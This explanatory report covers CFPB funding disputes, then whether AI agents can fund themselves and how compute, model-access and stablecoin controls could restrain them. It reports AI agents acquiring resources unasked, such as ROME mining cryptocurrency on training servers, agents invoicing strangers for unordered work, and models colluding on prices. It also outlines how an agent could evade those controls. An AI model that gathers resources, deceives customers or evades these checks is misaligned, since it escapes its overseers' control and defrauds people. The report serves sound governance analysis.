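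Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argued that the ruling created a serious problem under the Appropriations Clause by letting the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's revenue when there were no profits. The Supreme Court had applied the clause because the CFPB's money would otherwise go to the Treasury, and the Federal Reserve sends the Treasury nothing during losses. But the Office of Legal Counsel itself noted that every dollar paid to the bureau reduces what the Treasury eventually receives. The Supreme Court had also upheld the funding while the Federal Reserve was losing money, although nobody had asked it what "combined earnings" meant.

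The full appeals court ruled in June 2026. Berry (2026), in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, reported that the court upheld the March 2025 injunction and blocked the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the workforce. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* described a narrower result, in which the court declined to approve a plan to lay off about half of the remaining staff and left the trial judge to review it first. In both accounts, the layoffs could not go ahead immediately.

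On 25 September 2026, a federal judge in Oregon ruled for more than 20 state attorneys general in a separate case they had brought. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026), the judge held that Vought's refusal was unlawful and violated the separation of powers. Mark Paoletta, who had replaced Vought as acting director, must request the money the bureau needs. Two other judges had made similar decisions (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). The administration had already suspended the refusal policy before the Oregon ruling, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

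In late 2026 the CFPB still had its own income, but under a much lower cap, and a court had ordered its acting director to request the money. Control by funding normally depends on a body wanting money and its overseer being able to refuse. At the CFPB, Congress had granted the money, but the acting director did not want it. The bureau's independence from annual appropriations did not protect it from him, so it relied on its employees' union, the states and the courts to enforce Congress's decision.

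A change in the law would be harder to challenge. As Vought prepared to leave in July 2026, he told a House panel that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and urged Congress to cut its funding and powers further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

### Private gifts and Venezuelan oil money

Congress chose the source of the CFPB's money, but it did not choose the private donation offered for military pay in 2025 or the proceeds of Venezuelan oil sales that the executive branch held in accounts abroad in 2026.

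A gift for soldiers' pay adds outside money to something Congress funds, so it is augmentation unless a statute allows it. The natural legal basis for taking the donation is one of the statutes that let some agencies accept gifts. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 definition, a law that lets a department spend gifts on a stated purpose could count as an appropriation. The question is then whether Congress meant such a law to cover ordinary pay. Permission to accept money for a museum or a hospital would not obviously extend to wages that Congress decides on every year.

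Donations for military pay also raise a constitutional objection that would not apply to most gifts. Alexander Hamilton explained in *The Federalist* that the two-year limit on army appropriations is meant to make Congress vote regularly on whether to keep an army. If donors could pay soldiers after Congress's money ran out, a president could keep part of the army without that vote. One donation can cover only a small part of the military payroll, so the greater risk is that later presidents would treat it as a precedent.

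The legal position of the oil money depends first on who owns it. If it belongs to the United States, the miscellaneous receipts rule requires it to go to the Treasury. Holding it in a foreign bank would not change that, because the Supreme Court considered where the CFPB's money would otherwise have gone, not where it was held. If the money belongs to Venezuela and American officials are only looking after it, the executive has a reasonable case for keeping it out of the Treasury.

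Officials who choose what the money buys have much of an owner's power, so ownership does not settle everything. The majority on the Iran-Contra committees made the same point about the Enterprise. The GAO uses a more practical test in its augmentation decisions, which is whose bills the money pays. Suppose officials release $100 million from such an account, of which $90 million pays Venezuelan hospital staff and $10 million pays for American troops stationed nearby. The $90 million pays an American agency's bills only if Congress had given an agency the job of paying those staff. The $10 million replaces money that the Defense Department would otherwise have had to request from Congress.

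Congress could apply this test only if it saw the account's records. The constitutional duty to publish accounts covers only "public Money", so an administration that considers the funds Venezuelan could say the duty does not apply. The reporting rules for intelligence spending would apply only if an intelligence agency spent the money or someone used it for covert action. Congress would need to demand the records or pass a law requiring regular reports on the account.

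## Whether AI systems can pay their own costs, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026 the best AI models could complete a large share of paid freelance projects to a client's standard. But when two research groups gave leading models real money to run businesses that year, every business lost money.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps by using software, accounts and services. It needs compute, meaning chips and processing time. The person or firm that pays for this compute is the agent's sponsor and can normally stop the agent by ending payment. The sponsor loses that power if the agent can earn enough to cover its own costs.

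### Why researchers began testing for it

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal has a use for resources, because money, energy and computing power help with nearly everything. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument widely known. The argument concerns what a capable system would have reason to do, and for years no system was capable enough to test it.

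Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help, and found it ineffective at both. Later that year, Megan Kinniment and colleagues from the same group published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They used "autonomous replication and adaptation" to mean a set of abilities that included acquiring resources, making copies and coping with unexpected obstacles. Earning money and buying compute were among the steps involved. They tested four agents on 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

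RepliBench, a set of tests the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divided the problem into 20 groups of tasks. These covered obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying the model onto new computers and keeping it running there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could set up rented cloud servers, but they struggled with know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies a customer's identity before serving them.

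Allowing ten attempts makes sense for a safety test, since one success may be enough to cause harm, but it is less suited to measuring whether an agent could support itself, because the agent would have to pay for the nine failures too.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels by which an agent could gradually stop needing a sponsor.

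| Level | What the agent can do | Who pays | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with software and online services | The sponsor | Ending the program or cancelling its accounts |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its costs | The agent, from its income | Shutting down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new copies of itself on other machines | The copies, from their income | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
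| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own code and methods when conditions change | The copies, from their income | Nothing that one company or government could easily do alone |

At level 2, the agent has another source of money, so the sponsor can no longer control it through funding. The sponsor can still switch it off, because it runs on one machine or account. At level 3, the sponsor loses that control too, because the agent can have copies running elsewhere.

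An agent would not have to go through the levels in this order. One that ran on stolen compute could copy itself without ever earning anything. But an agent that pays for its compute gains little from copying itself before it makes a profit, because every copy adds to the losses.

Qu and colleagues expect such agents to keep their money in a cryptocurrency wallet, software that holds the keys controlling a sum of cryptocurrency. They describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. Each copy could have its own wallet and keep all its income, or all the copies could share a wallet with the developer. Alternatively, each copy could have a private wallet and pay part of its surplus into a shared one, much like a tax.

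With the shared wallet, the developer stays in control because they can withdraw the money. Qu and colleagues think the shared and mixed arrangements are more likely to appear early because they make money for the developer. If so, someone may still have a claim on the income of the first agents that cover their costs. Qu and colleagues also argue that developers have reasons to make agents more independent. An agent that depends less on any one platform is harder for a platform to disrupt, and some people may release independent agents as experiments. The second reason seems stronger, since a developer who wants income has little reason to give up the wallet.

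### The break-even condition

An agent reaches level 2 when it meets the break-even condition, meaning that its expected income over some period at least covers all its running costs:

expected income ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference is the cost of running the model, and tools are the fees for using outside software and services. Cloud is the cost of renting servers and storage, transactions are payment fees, and retries are money spent on failed work.

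Suppose an agent takes on 20 freelance jobs in a week at $200 each, and clients pay only for work they accept. Each job uses $50 of inference and $5 of tools. The agent's server costs $40 a week, and each payment it receives costs $2 in fees. The last column shows the same agent using $150 of inference for each job.

| | 3 of 20 jobs accepted | 6 of 20 accepted | 8 of 20 accepted | 8 of 20 accepted, costlier model |
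|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $600 | $1,200 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Inference for accepted jobs | $150 | $300 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Tools for accepted jobs | $15 | $30 | $40 | $40 |
| Cloud | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Transactions | $6 | $12 | $16 | $16 |
| Failed jobs (inference and tools) | $935 | $770 | $660 | $1,860 |
| Total cost | $1,146 | $1,152 | $1,156 | $3,156 |
| Result | −$546 | +$48 | +$444 | −$1,556 |

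The result depends on how many jobs fail. When clients accept only three of the 20 jobs, the other 17 account for 82% of the agent's spending. The server and payment fees together never cost more than $56.

The agent's total costs hardly change between the first three columns, because it pays for every attempt whether or not the client does. Its break-even acceptance rate is the cost of one attempt divided by what an accepted job brings in after fees. Including each job's $2 share of the server, that is $57 / $198, or about 29%. With the better model, which costs three times as much, the rate rises to $157 / $198, or about 79%, so that model is worth using only if it succeeds far more often.

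An agent can meet the condition on average and still run out of money. If each job has a 30% chance of acceptance, the agent's surplus would average $48 a week. But in about one week in nine, clients would accept three jobs or fewer, and the agent would lose at least $546. It needs savings or a sponsor to get through those weeks.

### What happens when the sponsor stops paying

An agency with outside income can lose its whole grant and continue at a smaller size, but an AI agent that doesn't break even can't, because its income depends on what it spends.

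Suppose a sponsor has been covering the $546 weekly loss in the first column and then stops. The agent has $600 from the previous week, which pays for the server and ten jobs. At the same acceptance rate, those jobs bring in about $300, enough for about five jobs the next week, and those five bring in enough for about two the week after. In the fourth week, the agent cannot pay for even one job. Above the break-even point, the sponsor's withdrawal would have no effect. Outside income weakens a public body's overseer gradually, but for an agent like this one, nearly all of the change happens at the break-even point.

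However, an agent that has run out of money may not be permanently gone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlast their owners, describes such an agent as bankrupt rather than dead, because anyone can revive it with a small payment as long as other people keep running the network that stores it. A sponsor who wants to end an agent by cutting off its money would have to be sure that nobody else will pay to revive it.

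Qu and colleagues accept that agents are too expensive to support themselves in the near term, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time. Software can stop and wait at very little cost, while a company has to keep paying staff and rent. The argument is sound, but the agent still needs some line of work in which it makes money.

### Whether agents can do paid work

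The best evidence on paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in 2025. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed for money, including animation, architectural plans, product design and data analysis. The median project time was 11.5 hours and the median price was $200. The average price was $632.60. Trained reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

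At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Scale Labs found that nearly half of the failures involved poor quality and over a third involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited the 2.5% score as evidence that agents were still far from supporting themselves.

That evidence is now out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the newer Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, about twice GPT-6 Astra's 20.8%.

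The testers also limited each agent's spending per project, so their results give a rough idea of what successful work costs. Dividing the limit by the success rate gives the most an agent would have spent on inference for each accepted project, including its spending on failed ones.

| System | Date of result | Success rate | Spending limit per project | Maximum cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
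| Manus | 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | $50 | about $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 | about $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | about $950 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | $120 (assumed) | about $290 |

The assumed $120 is Fable 5's limit reduced by 20%, because Anthropic charged 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. Actual costs were probably lower in most rows, since the Center for AI Safety set its July limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them.

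Higher success rates have improved these figures more than lower prices have. The score rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2. If both models used the same amount of computing on each project, that improvement alone would reduce the inference cost of an accepted project by 57%, compared with 20% from the price cut.

On these assumptions, Fable 5.2 would lose money on a typical $200 project, because it would earn about $83 per attempt on average and use $120 of inference. On projects at the average price of $632.60, it would earn about $261 per attempt and make a profit. This estimate holds only if expensive projects are no harder for the model than cheap ones. The July tests provide some evidence for that, since success rates were no lower on projects that had taken humans longer.

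So an agent using the best available model could, on paper, already pay for its own inference through freelance work if somebody gave it a steady supply of the larger projects. The index does not test whether the agent could get that supply, because every project comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, and Scale Labs left out work that requires talking to clients. In a review for the research group Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded that the tasks in the index and two similar tests were too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do a whole job.

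Epoch AI then tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent that depends on clients may earn nothing for work that meets only two-thirds of a brief.

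Agents would also have trouble judging which of their work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index and adjusted it until its results matched human reviewers' decisions on older models. On newer models it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when the human reviewers had passed 6.3%. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although its 3D model was crude. An agent that cannot recognize its failures will send them to clients, which wastes the clients' time, damages the agent's reputation and makes it harder for the agent to get the next job.

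### Whether agents can run a business

AI models have made money from simple simulated businesses since early 2025. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine in a test called Vending-Bench. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for a human tester. In some runs, even the best models lost track of deliveries and never recovered.

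In the later, harder version, the simulated year includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version, several models ran machines on the same street, and Claude Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed.

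These results show that models can now handle stock, prices and suppliers over a long period. But the simulation provides the customers, who walk past the machine on a busy street, so the model never has to make strangers aware of its business.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tested the idea with a real business in Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models and better tools largely eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money. The shop still depended on people to restock it, and its customers were mostly Anthropic employees who already knew about it and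 found it interesting.

Two groups removed those advantages in 2026. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the research group Bottleneck Labs gave the model a working iPhone app with 61 users and told it to grow the business. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The agent's balance had fallen from $350 to $250.50, but the total loss was $447. Most of that was presumably the cost of running the model, which Bottleneck Labs paid.

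The group then gave seven leading models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible (Bottleneck Labs, *7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). The agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing from customers. They spent about $360 of the money they were given, and inference cost about $2,800.

That comes to about $400 of inference for each agent, more than the $300 it started with. If the agents had paid for inference themselves, the average one would have run out of money in about two days, even though most of them chose to sit idle most of the time. One sat idle for over 40 hours without a break.

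Two of the agents also invoiced strangers a total of $12,431 for work that nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices as soon as it found out. If the recipients had paid about a quarter of that amount, the experiment would have covered its costs. The agents would then have looked self-supporting from the bank balance alone, although raising money this way would have been closer to fraud than to trade.

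Andon Labs ran a larger test in the following months and published it in December. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, websites and a way to take payments. They could not contact strangers uninvited. They had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

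| Model | Sales from five businesses | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $18 | $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $95 | $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $130 | $311 | $256 |

According to the figures for individual businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 lost money, and their losses add up to $2,742. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) puts the revenue at $698, so the agents spent roughly $5 for each dollar they took in. If these figures leave out the cost of running the models, the real losses were larger.

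GPT-6.2 Astra came first on average profit without selling anything, having concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable plan. According to 新智元, Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Claude's businesses found buyers. The two most popular made four sales each, but the one that sold funeral programs lost $503 on two sales.

A new human business would rarely make a profit in 77 hours either, and some of these companies might have done better with a few months to build a reputation. The ban on contacting strangers also removed a common way to find a first customer, although the agents in the Bottleneck Labs test had no such ban and still earned nothing.

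Taken with the freelance results, the tests suggest that the main obstacle has shifted from doing the work to finding customers. In 2025 agents could not do most of the work. By late 2026 the best model could do a good part of it, but agents were very poor at finding paying customers. In the Andon Labs test, the agents spent about $287 for every sale, and the average sale brought in about $58. The break-even condition has no separate term for the cost of finding customers, although advertising could count as a tool.

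An agent can earn some kinds of income without winning clients one at a time. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides, who wrote that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week through a platform's payments. That is about ten cents a post. They also cite a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, which comes to about $168 for a full week. An agent that earned $200 a week at that running cost would have about $32 left for other expenses. It would come close to breaking even, but a change to the platform's payment rules could end its income.

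Trading needs no customers, and several research groups have built trading agents. Qu and colleagues note that profitable opportunities fade over time, so they think a lasting agent would have to keep changing its methods.

### Where agents' money has come from

Some agents have had far more money than any of these businesses earned. The money came from gifts, speculation or their creators. In one case, an agent used computing power that its owner had not meant to give it. Some of these sources can last longer than others.

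| Source | What it depends on | A comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| Earned income | Customers who want what the agent sells | Crypto AG's sales of cipher machines |
| Gifts | Donors who stay interested | Saudi payments to the Contras |
| Speculation | Buyers who expect the price to rise | James I's baronetcies, which lost most of their value |
| Taking | An owner who does not notice or cannot prevent it | Philip IV's confiscation of the Templars' wealth |
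| Seed money | A founder who pays at the start | The CIA's original capital for its insurance companies |

Only earned income and reliable trading profits would show that an agent can meet the break-even condition. Money from other sources is weak evidence of the agent's abilities, but it still matters for control because it can keep the agent running after its original sponsor stops paying.

Truth Terminal became rich through gifts and speculation. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created the chatbot and gave it an account on the social network X, where its strange posts attracted a following. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October somebody else created GOAT, a cryptocurrency token based on one of the chatbot's running jokes. Truth Terminal promoted the token, people sent some to its wallet, and for a time GOAT's total market value exceeded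 $1 billion. The BBC called Truth Terminal a "crypto millionaire" in 2025.

Nobody had bought a service from Truth Terminal. The tokens were valuable because other people wanted to own them, and a holder who sold a large number at once would have pushed the price down. Ayrey also still oversaw the project and could intervene. Qu and colleagues observe that most agents of this kind depend on issuing such tokens, which leaves them vulnerable if a platform changes its rules.

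Even so, the gift alone was large compared with what an agent costs. $50,000 would pay for about a year of inference at the average rate in the seven-model test, about $133 a day, or more than five years at a dollar an hour. A single admirer can therefore cover an agent's running costs, which customers have not yet done for any agent.

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source project meant to make an agent's survival depend on its earnings. Each agent has a wallet and pays for its own computing. When its balance falls, it switches to cheaper models, and when the money runs out, it stops. The design closely follows the break-even condition and would let a successful agent pay for copies of itself.

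But a creator has to fund the wallet before the agent can do anything, so a running Automaton is not evidence of income. An agent that starts with $100 and loses $10 a week will run for ten weeks. During that time, an observer could distinguish it from one that covers its costs only by checking its accounts. The same was true of Air America, where some sales were really payments from the CIA.

In a technical report at the end of 2025, researchers working with the Chinese technology company Alibaba described how its ROME agent had used computing resources without buying them. While they were training ROME, Alibaba's cloud security system raised alarms about activity on the training servers. The researchers traced the activity to the agent, which had been using some of the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to and its tasks did not require it.

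The incident fits Omohundro's argument that systems will acquire resources whatever their goal, but is weak evidence for it. The researchers attributed the behavior to the training process, in which a model tries many actions, some unrelated to the task. They did not show that ROME was trying to get money or had any plan for spending it.

Mining also added to Alibaba's costs. But an agent that takes its compute without paying can break even much more easily. If mining produces $1 of cryptocurrency from $5 of computing, anyone who pays for the computing loses $4, while an agent that uses someone else's computing gains $1. The Iran-Contra Enterprise made its surplus in a similar way, by selling missiles that the Defense Department had already paid for. Limiting an agent's budget does not prevent this, because the agent never has to ask for the money. Alibaba learned of the mining from a security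 alarm.

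## Withholding compute and payments from an AI system, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent with its own money still needs companies to provide computing power, access to a model and a way to pay. Any of them can refuse, and refusal works equally well whether the agent earned its money, was given it or took it. Refusal could therefore replace some of the control a sponsor loses when an agent no longer needs the sponsor's funding.

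In late 2026, US law on withholding compute dealt mainly with large numbers of chips for Chinese companies. A single AI agent uses too few chips for those rules to affect it, so it would mostly be up to private companies, under their own terms, to refuse it compute.

| Seller | Grounds for refusing | Speed | What the agent could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Export law, sales contracts | Slow, because it affects only future deliveries | Chips already in use |
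| Cloud providers | Terms of service, export law for some large customers | Minutes, once someone notices | Another provider or a private machine |
| Companies selling access to models | Terms of service | Minutes, once someone notices | A model that anyone can download |
| Stablecoin issuers | Terms of service, sanctions, court orders | Minutes to carry out, often much longer to obtain an order | Cryptocurrencies without an issuer |
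| Payment services for agents | Terms of service, limits that the user has set | Before the payment goes through | Direct transfers between wallets |

### Why compute looked like the best lever

The main case for controlling AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are public. They argued that compute is easier to control because it has four properties:

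- It is detectable. Large AI projects need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Only about 140 data centers in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023.
- It is excludable. Whoever has a chip can disconnect a user, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time.
- It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Few firms make it. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center chips.

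These properties make compute most useful for controlling how companies train new models. Sastry and colleagues admit that a single copy of a finished model needs relatively little compute, so officials would find it extremely difficult to tell which computers were running it. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated, partly to protect privacy. A self-funding agent would probably be a copy of a finished model, so its computing would be hard to detect and, under their recommendation, unregulated.

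### Export controls on chips and rented compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips. Its policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May it said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters had to check their customers and list remote users to get a license.

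Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could usually rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that export controls did not cover cloud computing. BIS (2026) described its new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip exports.

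The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS made it public. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment period, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Once a government decides to impose such a control, it can therefore do so within days.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above a total processing performance of 12,000,000, and data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips that a data center bought for another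 purpose and later starts using for such customers. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also require licenses, with an exception for some American companies.

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The law firm Perkins Coie equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip, which puts the threshold at about 760 chips. An agent on an eight-chip server would use about 1% of that, so a Chinese company could run more than 90 such agents in one data center without crossing the threshold. The rule also depends on where a customer is headquartered, and an agent without a company behind it has no headquarters.

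BIS enforces the rule mostly by threatening to withhold future chips. Data centers that already served these customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". Medieval kings repaid lenders when they expected to borrow again, and the threat works in a similar way on a provider that expects to need more American chips, but it is weaker against one that already has all the chips it wants. Guidance from BIS (2026) had also confirmed in May 2026 that legitimate data center operators could keep using chips they already had.

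Despite export controls, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of data from the research firm SemiAnalysis. That is about 15 times the power of a 100-megawatt data center, which Sastry and colleagues considered easy to detect. Officials may be able to detect a large data center without being able to stop chips from reaching it.

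### Checking where chips are

Export controls would work better if officials knew where each chip was after its sale. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced chips. As of mid-November 2026, senators were considering adding it to the annual defense bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspecting facilities, having companies attest to where their chips are, and having chips send location signals.

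One way to use such signals is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometers away. Such a reply to a server in Texas would show that the chip was not in Beijing, but not which building it was in.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing, so the claim depends on his account.

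Nvidia's later actions support him. Around 1 December it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia made the announcement days before its chief executive was due to testify to a Senate committee about export controls.

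Location checks can reveal a smuggled chip, but they do not show what program a chip is running. An agent that rents an ordinary server in an allowed country would pass every check.

### Cloud providers and identity checks

Cloud providers are better placed to stop an agent because they control the machine it runs on. Their terms of service generally let them suspend an account for fraud or abuse, and suspension takes minutes. They can also monitor how customers use compute and power, and Alibaba found its ROME agent mining cryptocurrency after this kind of monitoring raised an alarm. But a provider would have little reason to investigate an agent doing lawful freelance work, because it would look much like any other customer.

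A know-your-customer check works earlier, when someone opens an account. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to determine which customers were foreign and verify their identities. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. A year later the department had not finalized the rule. Even a final rule would have done little about an agent using an American's account.

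An identity check does not stop an agent if someone opens an account for it and hands over the password, which the agent can pay them to do. The check still helps because it connects the account to a person whom the authorities can question, and because finding willing people costs money. Agents can also avoid the check by renting from markets such as Akash, where owners of spare computers accept cryptocurrency. These markets are smaller than the main cloud providers, and an agent that uses them has to trust a stranger's machine with the keys to its wallet.

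### Companies that sell access to models

The most capable models of late 2026 ran on computers that their developers or the developers' cloud partners controlled. Customers sent requests and paid for the answers, so a developer could end a customer's access by canceling a digital key. The developer needed no court order, because its terms of service let it choose its customers.

Developers have used this freedom for purposes unrelated to self-funding agents. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its advanced models. Each document could verify only one organization every 90 days, which would slow an agent that needed a new account for every copy. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned by companies in countries such as China.

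Resellers make it harder for a developer to refuse service to an AI agent. Qu and colleagues point to OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models and accepts cryptocurrency. A developer may not know which of OpenRouter's requests come from the agent and has to rely on OpenRouter to block it, although the developer can threaten to cut off OpenRouter altogether.

An agent that loses access to these models can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. No seller can take back a downloaded copy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some unpublished model weights, but the November 2026 rule formally removed that control too.

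### Freezing stablecoins

Qu and colleagues expect agents to use cryptocurrency because an agent has no legal identity with which to open a bank account. As they argue, nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the underlying network, but some issuers can freeze the coins it holds. Many agents would probably hold stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers keep the price fixed to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The largest issuers can blacklist any wallet's address, after which the network rejects transfers of their coins from it.

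Stablecoin issuers have frozen funds many times. In August 2022 Circle, which issues USDC, froze about $75,000 in addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, after the US Treasury sanctioned the service. In November 2023 Tether froze about $225 million that American investigators had linked to a human trafficking and fraud network in Southeast Asia.

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, makes this ability a legal requirement. Issuers licensed under the act must be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy their coins, and must obey lawful orders to do so. American exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's coins only if that issuer has the same ability. Issuers must also follow anti-money-laundering rules. The act takes effect by 18 January 2027.

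An order under the act has to identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity, so the authorities must first find the agent's wallet and connect it to something unlawful, which supporting oneself is not. An agent can create a new address in seconds at no cost, and if it expects a freeze, it can exchange its stablecoins for bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, mostly in ether, and no company could freeze the ether in the hackers' wallets.

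However, an agent that gives up stablecoins has to accept a currency whose price can fall sharply in a day, and fewer businesses may take that currency as payment. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars can also refuse to deal with an address. A freeze is therefore more effective against an agent that has built up savings in one place than against one that spends its income as it arrives.

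### Payment systems with spending limits

Companies have begun to build payment systems meant for AI agents. They differ in whether a person has to approve what the agent spends.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced the x402 payment protocol in May 2025. When an AI agent requests data or a service from a website, the site replies with a price and the long-unused web code 402, which means "payment required". The agent signs a payment, usually in stablecoins, and repeats the request. The site checks the payment itself or through a company called a facilitator, and then delivers. The agent needs no account or name. A facilitator can refuse to process a payment, but the seller can use another facilitator or verify payments itself.

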